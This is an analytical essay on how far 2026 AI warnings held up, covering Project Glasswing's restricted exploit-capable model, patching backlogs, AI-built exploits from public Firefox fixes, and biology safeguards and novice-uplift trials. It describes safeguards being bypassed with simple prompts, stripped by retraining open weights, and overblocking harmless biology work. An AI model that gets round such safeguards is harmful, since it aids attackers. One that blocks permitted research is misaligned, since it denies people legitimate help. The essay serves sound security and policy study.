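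Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to hack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. The model reads a program, works out where it might fail, tests its guesses and writes an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic's announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives two examples of flaws the model found. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The other was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

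Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons for limiting access.

The length of the head start depended on when an organisation got the model.

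| Group | First access | Time before GLM-5.3's release |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple | March or early April | About 5 to 6 months |
| More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software | April | Just under 5 months |
| About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | June | Just under 3 months at most |
| Everyone else | None | Notice, but no access |

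Power, water and healthcare organisations mostly joined in June. They tend to be slow to replace their systems, so some of the defenders who needed the most time had the shortest head start. Organisations without access still had almost five months' notice that such attacks were coming. They could search their code with weaker public models and install updates faster.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight model of this class was released less than three months later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity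 Gains* reports. A defender who took the prediction to mean at least six months would have had less than half that time, although one model does not refute a prediction about many companies.

GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. In Anthropic's tests, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic had released in June, shortly before the US government forced the company to suspend it temporarily. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, Z.ai reported scores of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78 percent for Mythos 5 (Baptista and Chen). Attackers therefore got roughly the ability that defenders had received in April, while some defenders had moved on to a better model.

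GLM-5.3 also came with weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Even strong safeguards would have given limited protection, because people with a model's parameters can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

### Finding flaws was easier than fixing them

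Before a flaw becomes harmless, somebody has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and publish a fix, and users have to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, and the other steps soon became the bottleneck.

Anthropic published a progress report on 22 May under the same title as its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the industry's scale. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version.

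Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. The table shows how far work on the serious flaws had progressed.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
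| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had a fix, partly because the work was new. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

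The numbers had improved only a little by early September, when Anthropic updated its public ledger of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in the ledger. Anthropic said it had by then found 26,153 possible flaws of all severities, but the ledger listed only 2,736. By November it showed 217 fixes.

These counts understate how much defenders repaired. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in September, more than twice as many as the ledger. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes. Anthropic had also updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so an increase of 15 in two months may reflect its record-keeping more than the pace of repair.

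More importantly, the ledger leaves out most of what the partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one browser version outnumber all the fixes in the ledger. The internet company Cloudflare told Anthropic it had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Yet Mosk's data show no publicly disclosed flaws in Cloudflare's products in April and May, and about one a month from June to September. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix it without telling anyone, and its customers don't have to install anything.

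Garrity raises doubts about the quality of the findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. It is uncertain whether this difference holds for the partners' findings, because many partners checked their own. If it does, the number of serious flaws would be nearer 6,000 than the reported 10,000.

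He also questions Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). But the withdrawn findings made up 9 percent of the ledger, about what Anthropic's rate implies. That share could rise, because maintainers had yet to resolve most of the other findings.

Delay also wastes some of the work. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. A finding doesn't protect anyone while it waits in a queue, and if others can find the same flaws within months, attackers may be able to as well.

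### Comparing firms with and without access

A rise in disclosed flaws after April could have come from other AI tools, which were also improving, rather than from Mythos Preview. Mosk therefore compared 13 large American organisations in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models. He used public records of software flaws from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

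The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. In simplified form, his equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed disclosures at all firms. The remaining difference, β, is the estimated effect of access. Mosk estimated it at 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by e^0.784, or about 2.2. For a typical Glasswing firm, which had disclosed 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more a month.

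Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not trivial. As far as Mosk could measure, firms did not get slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported. He also repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, so the two groups had not already been diverging at that time.

Not all of the increase came from Mythos Preview. Glasswing firms, unlike Chinese firms, could also use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released publicly in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about a 60 percent increase in disclosures. Money probably explains part of the rest. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that a surge in spending could have uncovered many of these flaws with older models. Whether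 the money or the model found the flaws hardly matters for judging the programme as a whole, because the money was part of the response to the warning.

The Chinese firms differ from the Glasswing firms in ways that could distort the comparison. They are much smaller, and Chinese law makes them report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month. They would have fallen if officials had tightened these rules in April, which would have made the effect of access look too large. Using only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, Mosk still found an increase of about 90 percent. The nine Russian firms in his data add almost nothing to the test because they had only ten flaws between them during the year.

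A comparison with 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle and Intel, gives an increase of only about 40 percent. This comparison stops at the end of May because some of these firms may have joined the programme in June. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. At least one of the 26 firms, Cloudflare, was not a proper comparison because it was using Mythos Preview by May. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. If other firms among the 26 had the model too, the 40 percent is too low.

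There is good evidence that the programme led firms to disclose many more flaws, although the exact multiple is uncertain. The benefit may also have spread beyond the partners. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' software. This suggests that they moved to code the model had not yet searched, though part of the shift may have begun before the launch.

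### Did attackers do less damage?

Before the launch, attackers were known to have used 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk finds that this share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number of flaws that attackers used did not measurably change, so the lower share does not show a large reduction in harm.

Both can be true because the total number of disclosed flaws grew, an effect Mosk calls dilution. Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws in a month and attackers use two of them. With a better tool, it finds another 200 that no attacker knew about. Attackers still use two, now out of 300, so the share they use falls by two thirds, but the firm's customers suffer just as many attacks.

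The number of flaws used in attacks is a better measure of harm, but such attacks are too rare for a precise estimate. The ranges below are calculated from Mosk's comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

| Flaws that attackers used | Estimated change | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| Within one month of disclosure | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Within three months of disclosure | −34% | −68% to +38% |

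The programme could have prevented half of these attacks or none of them, and the data would look much the same.

Chinese firms are a poor comparison here, though they work reasonably well for disclosures. The first public evidence that attackers had used a flaw in a Chinese product typically came 175 days after disclosure, while for Glasswing firms it came on the same day. In the period Mosk studied, attackers were known to have used only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms, so a few attacks discovered late could change the result. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

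Even a precise count of the harm avoided in these months would miss most of the benefit Anthropic hoped for. Project Glasswing was supposed to remove flaws before attackers had a similar model. Attackers could not download one until the end of August, and nearly all the attacks in Mosk's data happened before then. Many of the spring and summer attacks that used secret flaws also resulted from work done before April, which no repair programme could have undone.

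The same months may also make the extra disclosures look safer than they were. A widely used scoring system rated the newly disclosed flaws as at least as likely to be attacked as earlier ones. Researchers also published working exploits for about two thirds more of the Glasswing firms' flaws than before. But attackers did not use more of them. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable targets. A cheap model that builds exploits would relax that limit, so the pattern may not last.

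### When a fix helps the attacker

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and users' computers remain vulnerable until they install it. Specialists have long known this, but turning a fix into an attack used to take so much skill and time that few people did it.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 had changed this. The experiments, done for Epoch AI, used only information that was public when each version of a browser came out. The model built working attacks against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, though preparing the tests had cost much more. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed. The researchers told Mozilla about a further flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla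 fixed it on 27 October.

Both browsers now release updates every week, which may still be too slow. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and to shorten the time between writing a fix and releasing it. Keeping fixes private is harder for open-source projects, which normally work in public, and it offers less protection as models get better at reading finished programs.

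If a developer published a fix in May, users had more than three months to install it before an open-weight model could turn it into an attack, but if the same fix came out in October, they might have had two days. Much of the value of the head start was therefore the chance to publish fixes while few attackers could exploit them. That chance had passed for the thousands of findings that still had no published fix in September.

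Attackers were already moving quickly by then. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they began using a critical flaw in GitLab, where developers store and manage code, one day after it became public. Arghire doesn't report whether they used AI. An organisation that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

Installing an update does not always protect a system either. The maintainers of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, upgraded their GitLab server, but the upgrade left a flaw in the underlying Ruby software. They discovered the flaw after an attack and rebuilt the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). Mosk's finding that developers kept up with repairs therefore covers only part of the problem. His data show when a fix came out, but not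 how many people installed it.

### The flaws of October 2026

In the second half of October, developers learned of one serious flaw after another. Some called it "Black October".

The most publicised case involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server. *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that news of them leaked before a fix was ready, forcing PHP's developers to schedule emergency updates. Attackers had begun to use the flaws by 23 October, according to *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026).

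GitLab fixed a flaw, present in 12 years of releases, that could let someone without an account take over a server, according to *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used another GitLab flaw of the highest severity against Alpine Linux.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight such cases from about a week. In one, somebody posted unpublished Linux flaws to the wrong group chat.

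These flaws show that the most widely used software still had critical weaknesses after six months of Project Glasswing. That doesn't mean the programme failed, because defenders finding old flaws faster would also produce a wave of disclosures, and the fixes will make PHP and GitLab safer once users install them. The leaks were a separate problem, because a defender who finds a flaw first loses much of the advantage if the news gets out before the fix does.

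Much less is known about actual losses. A ransomware group called n0n broke into a company that provides computer services to the shipping industry, and through it reached more than 40 port authorities and shipping firms. Cimpanu does not link the attack to AI or to the new flaws. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals at the end of the month after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert cautions that the crypto industry is a poor guide to whether AI is causing new harm, because it has always suffered large thefts.

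Blanco reports that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a closed model, whose developer can see what criminals asked for and may report it. When criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see their requests, and the victim sees only the result. Investigators also need time, and nobody can yet say how much of the damage in October, if any, would not have happened without AI.

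### Was the warning exaggerated?

Anthropic gave two reasons for withholding the model. It predicted that the ability would soon spread to people who would misuse it, with consequences that "could be severe", and it argued that the same ability would help defenders more if they got it first. It was right about the spread, which came sooner than it expected, but the severity remains unproven. The increase in disclosures supports the argument about defenders, though a shortage of people to fix flaws limited how much the head start could achieve.

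In April the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He noted that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced the published findings with older and cheaper public models. But he agreed that the new models could write effective attacks without human help, and thought those panicking were right about the problem, if not about its exact timing. He thinks defenders have an advantage for now because finding a flaw so that it can be fixed is easier for AI than finding one and building an attack. He expects this advantage to shrink as stronger models become public.

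Schneier's criticism sharpened after the May progress report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check.

The evidence on finding flaws partly supports him. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested data-transfer tool, had already searched their code with several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reported five problems, only one of which was a real security flaw, of low severity. But Aisle's result is weaker evidence than it appears, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already pointed out is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work may be fewer false alarms and better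 judgement of which flaws are serious. Both save human time, which is what defenders lacked most. The model's lead on Epoch AI's hacking index came mostly from building exploits.

Schneier's complaint about secrecy is also partly fair. Publishing the details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could publish consistent totals, and in September the totals on its dashboard and in its ledger didn't match. Reliable figures are especially important when the company issuing the warning also sells the remedy. Anthropic planned to charge partners for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, and it had begun selling a tool that scans code with its public models.

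Lambert, who argued that the world could have coped with a leak in April, objects to the language of the warnings. He cites the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Lambert thinks a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than suddenly raising the risk. He treats the warnings as a prediction that open-weight models would soon do unprecedented harm, and in early October he expected that prediction to prove wrong.

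By the end of the month he was less sure. He now expects an expensive change in how the software industry works, and says he is nervous about his forecast. He still sees an important difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure breaking down, and so far the chaos has mostly been confined to companies that run large digital products. He says cyber security workers are under strain, but takes their extra effort as a sign that the system is responding.

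If the model had leaked in April, Mozilla and Microsoft would have faced attackers using it before making most of their repairs. An open release, though, would also have given the model to every defender at once, including the hospitals and volunteer maintainers who had no access. But many of them lacked the staff to act on more findings, so attackers would probably have gained more than defenders in the first months.

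Much of the dispute is about how bad an outcome has to be to justify a warning. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it admits the figure is hard to estimate. If an open release in April had raised that cost by 10 percent for five months, the extra loss would have been about $21 billion. Most people would not have noticed any collapse, and Lambert could reasonably have called the result manageable. But the extra loss would still have been about 200 times the $104 million in credits and donations that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing.

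## Biology: safeguards switched on before the danger was confirmed

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to count the way they count exploited software flaws, and even those counts are too small to show whether Project Glasswing helped. In 2025 two AI companies switched on stronger safeguards against biological weapons without having confirmed that their models were dangerous. Anthropic did so in May for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer.

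The largest trial since then suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little help with laboratory work, so the warning probably came early. If a model could enable novices to make a dangerous virus, experts' risk estimates imply that one month of protection would be worth roughly $700 million. A month of protection from the models of 2025 was worth far less, because they probably lacked that ability.

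### What the companies could not rule out

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires stronger safeguards for a model that crosses this threshold, and for one that Anthropic has not yet shown to be far enough below it, including when tests are inconclusive.

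In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained how it applied this rule. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not that model turned out to need them, because it wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice in running them.

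Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any model they had examined. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved less and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers questioning by experts, long virology tasks, and trials of whether Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a weapon. These mostly tested knowledge and planning, so they left open whether a novice with the model's help could do the work in a laboratory.

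When Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards, it was still trying to find out whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them later. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as if it could.

The first large laboratory trial to include Opus 4 began a month after the model's release, and its results came out eight months after that. If Anthropic had waited for this clearer answer before adding the extra safeguards, the model would have been public for nine months without them, and newer models would have replaced it by then.

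### What the safeguards do, and what they cost

The main safeguard on Opus 4 is a set of classifiers. These are separate AI models that check users' messages and the model's answers, and block an answer if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. They are meant to block long, repeated help with a difficult project more than single facts that anyone can look up.

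People can sometimes get around such safeguards with cleverly worded prompts. Anthropic therefore pays outsiders to find prompts that work reliably, watches for them online, and aims to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. By the time Opus 4 came out, testers had found a few prompts that might have worked. Anthropic also tightened its security so that criminals or terrorists could not easily steal the model's parameters, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers.

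Running the classifiers takes extra computing power. Anthropic called the amount moderate but did not say what it costs. The classifiers also inconvenience users through false alarms, which can far outnumber correct detections, as with warnings of any rare event. If one biology conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to make a weapon, classifiers that wrongly stop 1 percent of the others will interrupt about 1,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

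Users noticed this more in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the company's new top models in June. Fable 5 passed questions on some topics to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all topics, but biologists would have run into them much more often than accountants.

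Two months later Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company had come to think that the blocks it removed were unnecessary. Fable 5 still refused work in virology and toxicology, which includes much of the research behind vaccines and antidotes. Organisations doing biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted Mythos version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), which helps established laboratories more than students working alone.

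### Testing novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the laboratory trial, says this result prompted the trial. Nobody knew whether a model that could answer such questions could also help a beginner complete the laboratory work.

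Earlier evidence gave little cause for alarm. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 made at most a small difference to answers about creating a biological threat. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Both tests assessed only written work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that a claim of increased risk needs a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust test of that account. The 2025 safeguards were based on such an account, but it had been only partly tested.

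Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Opus 4, and the companies' classifiers were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used a harmless virus to work through tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and all the materials, but their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI.

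| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the first core task, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. AI seemed to help people get started, since a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

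The trial's results make a very large effect unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI helps novices far more with work that stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds; the share of correct answers rose a little more than threefold. On many of the tests, the models did better alone than when novices used them. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests the safeguards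 were of limited use at the time.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A better chatbot will not help novices much if they failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, but if they failed because the models gave bad advice, their failure is reassuring only until that advice improves.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out. They looked at the task of joining pieces of DNA, which begins with choosing the pieces and how to join them, a choice that a computer can make. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 members of the AI group as asking for the right materials, but many had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part was therefore 41 percent, compared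 with 21 percent if all 56 are counted.

If the models had steered all 60 people who began this task to the right choice, and they had then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate as those who did choose correctly, 25 people would have completed it instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The task was also only one of the three core tasks. But the models' mistakes clearly caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

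Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that manual skill is a weak defence in any case. They estimate that a beginner can learn the basic techniques in weeks, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basics. The trial supports their estimate for basic techniques, since more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells. It gives less support to the claim that the basics are enough, because fewer than 7 percent of that group completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. However, an attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks.

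### What the companies say about newer models

By June 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest model, Mythos 5, as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of a second threshold, for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

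This suggests that the alarm of May 2025 was about a year early rather than false. But this is the company's own judgement, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of these models as large as the 2025 one. Anthropic is now less likely to publish one because the focus of its tests has changed. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as past the threshold for novices and now concentrates on whether a model can replace or speed up experts.

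Tests of planning have continued. In a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.27 without the model and 0.68 with it, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. The plans written with the model's help still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, so they would have gone wrong.

Other companies have less evidence. In November the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either its Beam model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. It concluded in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that neither model gave them material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it was too small for a statistically significant result, one participant's unusual score distorted the figures, and comparing two models doesn't show how people would have done without either. Reflection has only just begun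 trials in real laboratories.

### What experts expected

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It gives the median expert's estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

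| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

So the experts expected safeguards to remove almost all of the added risk. But the last row assumes both that AI companies protect their models against misuse and that the law requires firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The study does not show how much of the benefit would come from the AI companies' measures alone.

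In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested o3 and found that it already matched the top virologists. Most of the participating experts had thought AI would not do so until after 2030, so they were wrong by at least five years, an error as large as the one about the Olympiad.

Forecasters and experts were wrong in the other direction about laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 of them to predict the results of the trial of 153 novices.

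| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Prediction of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI passed the written test years sooner than experts expected, but then helped beginners less than the experts had expected. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore an early sign of danger and may come well before the danger itself. The 1.5 percent figure in the first table is also hard to rely on, because the experts gave it for a test result that they probably thought meant more than it did.

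Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Few of them concluded from one trial of mid-2025 models that the risk was negligible.

### The value of one month of protection

The 2025 estimates imply a rough value for having safeguards in place a month sooner, assuming AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

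1. Safeguards reduce the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, or by 0.85 percentage points.
2. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people then causes 850 fewer expected deaths a year.
3. At $10 million per death, the American value of a statistical life, that is worth $8.5 billion a year.
4. Dividing by twelve gives about $708 million a month.

Every number in this is open to dispute. The table changes one at a time.

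| Change | Value of one month |
|---|---|
| None | $708 million |
| The epidemic kills a million people | $7.1 billion |
| AI raises the risk only to 0.7 percent, and safeguards bring it back to 0.3 percent | $333 million |
| Each death counts as $1.3 million | $92 million |
| AI companies' safeguards provide a tenth of the reduction | $71 million |
| There is a 5 percent chance that the model has the ability | $35 million |

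The number of deaths is a minimum, because the experts were asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave the 0.7 percent figure for a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5 to 25 percent. The $1.3 million is the worldwide average that Glennerster and colleagues used for pandemics, and it may be the fairer choice, since an epidemic would kill people in poor countries as well as rich ones. Together, the four changes that lower the value reduce it to about $220,000 a month.

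The last row matters most for the May 2025 decision. The experts' figure assumes that half of non-experts could make a virus with AI's help, but in the trial about 5 percent of the AI group completed an easier set of tasks, and that group did no better than people without AI. Anyone who had known this in May 2025 would have put the chance that Opus 4 had such an ability close to zero, but nobody knew it then. The trial's designers were planning for a 40 percent success rate with AI, so a 5 percent chance was not an unreasonably high guess.

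At $708 million a month, each percentage point of that chance is worth about $7 million. If the safeguards cost $10 million a month, including computing and users' lost time, they are worthwhile when the chance exceeds 1.4 percent. If each death is valued at $1.3 million instead, the chance has to exceed 11 percent. Anthropic has not published the cost, so it is impossible to say whether the 2025 decision was worthwhile by this measure. It looks reasonable to me at the higher value of a life and doubtful at the lower one, unless the epidemic would be much larger than the minimum.

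The calculation also assumes that every company with a comparable model protects it. If one doesn't, an attacker will use that model, and the other companies' safeguards will achieve little. For the same reason, the benefit ends, or nearly ends, when an open-weight model reaches the same ability. If that takes four months, the whole head start would be worth at most $2.8 billion on the first row's figures. Once such a model is available, protection has to come from measures that don't depend on the developer, such as screening DNA orders and using disease surveillance to limit outbreaks.

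The table omits the benefit of practice, which Anthropic wanted. It spent the year after May 2025 finding weaknesses in its classifiers while a failure was unlikely to kill anyone. When it concluded that its models had become more dangerous, it already had a working system, though the needless blocks of June 2026 show that it had not solved the problem of false alarms.

### Judging an alarm when the harm is rare

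No known epidemic has come from a chatbot's advice, but this is very weak evidence against the companies. Suppose one analyst believes AI has raised the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1.5 percent, another believes it is still 0.3 percent, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. After a year without an epidemic, the observer should put the first analyst's chances of being right at 49.7 percent. It would take 57 such years to halve the odds in that analyst's favour. If safeguards are working, quiet years are even weaker evidence, because the safeguards make an epidemic less likely even if the risk without them is high.

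Repeating the eight-week laboratory trial would be far more informative than waiting half a century to see whether an epidemic occurs. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a repeat in 2026 to find that 7 percent of novices with AI finish the core tasks. They said a result of 25 percent would lead them to more than double their estimate of the risk, and a result of 50 percent would raise it to 1.3 percent. A trial the size of the 2025 one would almost certainly detect a rise from 5 to 25 percent.

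Attempts at misuse are another source of evidence. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges some users have asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, and that many scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. A company usually can't tell whether such a user is a terrorist, a novelist or a student. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to obtain a weapon, but they don't see the conversations. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes a centre where companies and agencies could compare what they know. She expects a "complex window of ambiguity" in biology, because real cases are rare and companies and governments have no established way to share information about them.

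A precaution that nobody can prove unnecessary also tends to stay in place. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might drop the new safeguards if Opus 4 did not need them, but it did not say what result would be enough to show this. In July 2026 it gave Claude Opus 5 the same level of protection, by then on the grounds that the model could help people make known weapons. If Anthropic's models had stopped improving, the trial of 153 novices would have been a good reason to relax the safeguards, though biologists would have had to argue over whether one inconclusive trial was enough.

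## Who acts on an AI warning: the United States in 2026

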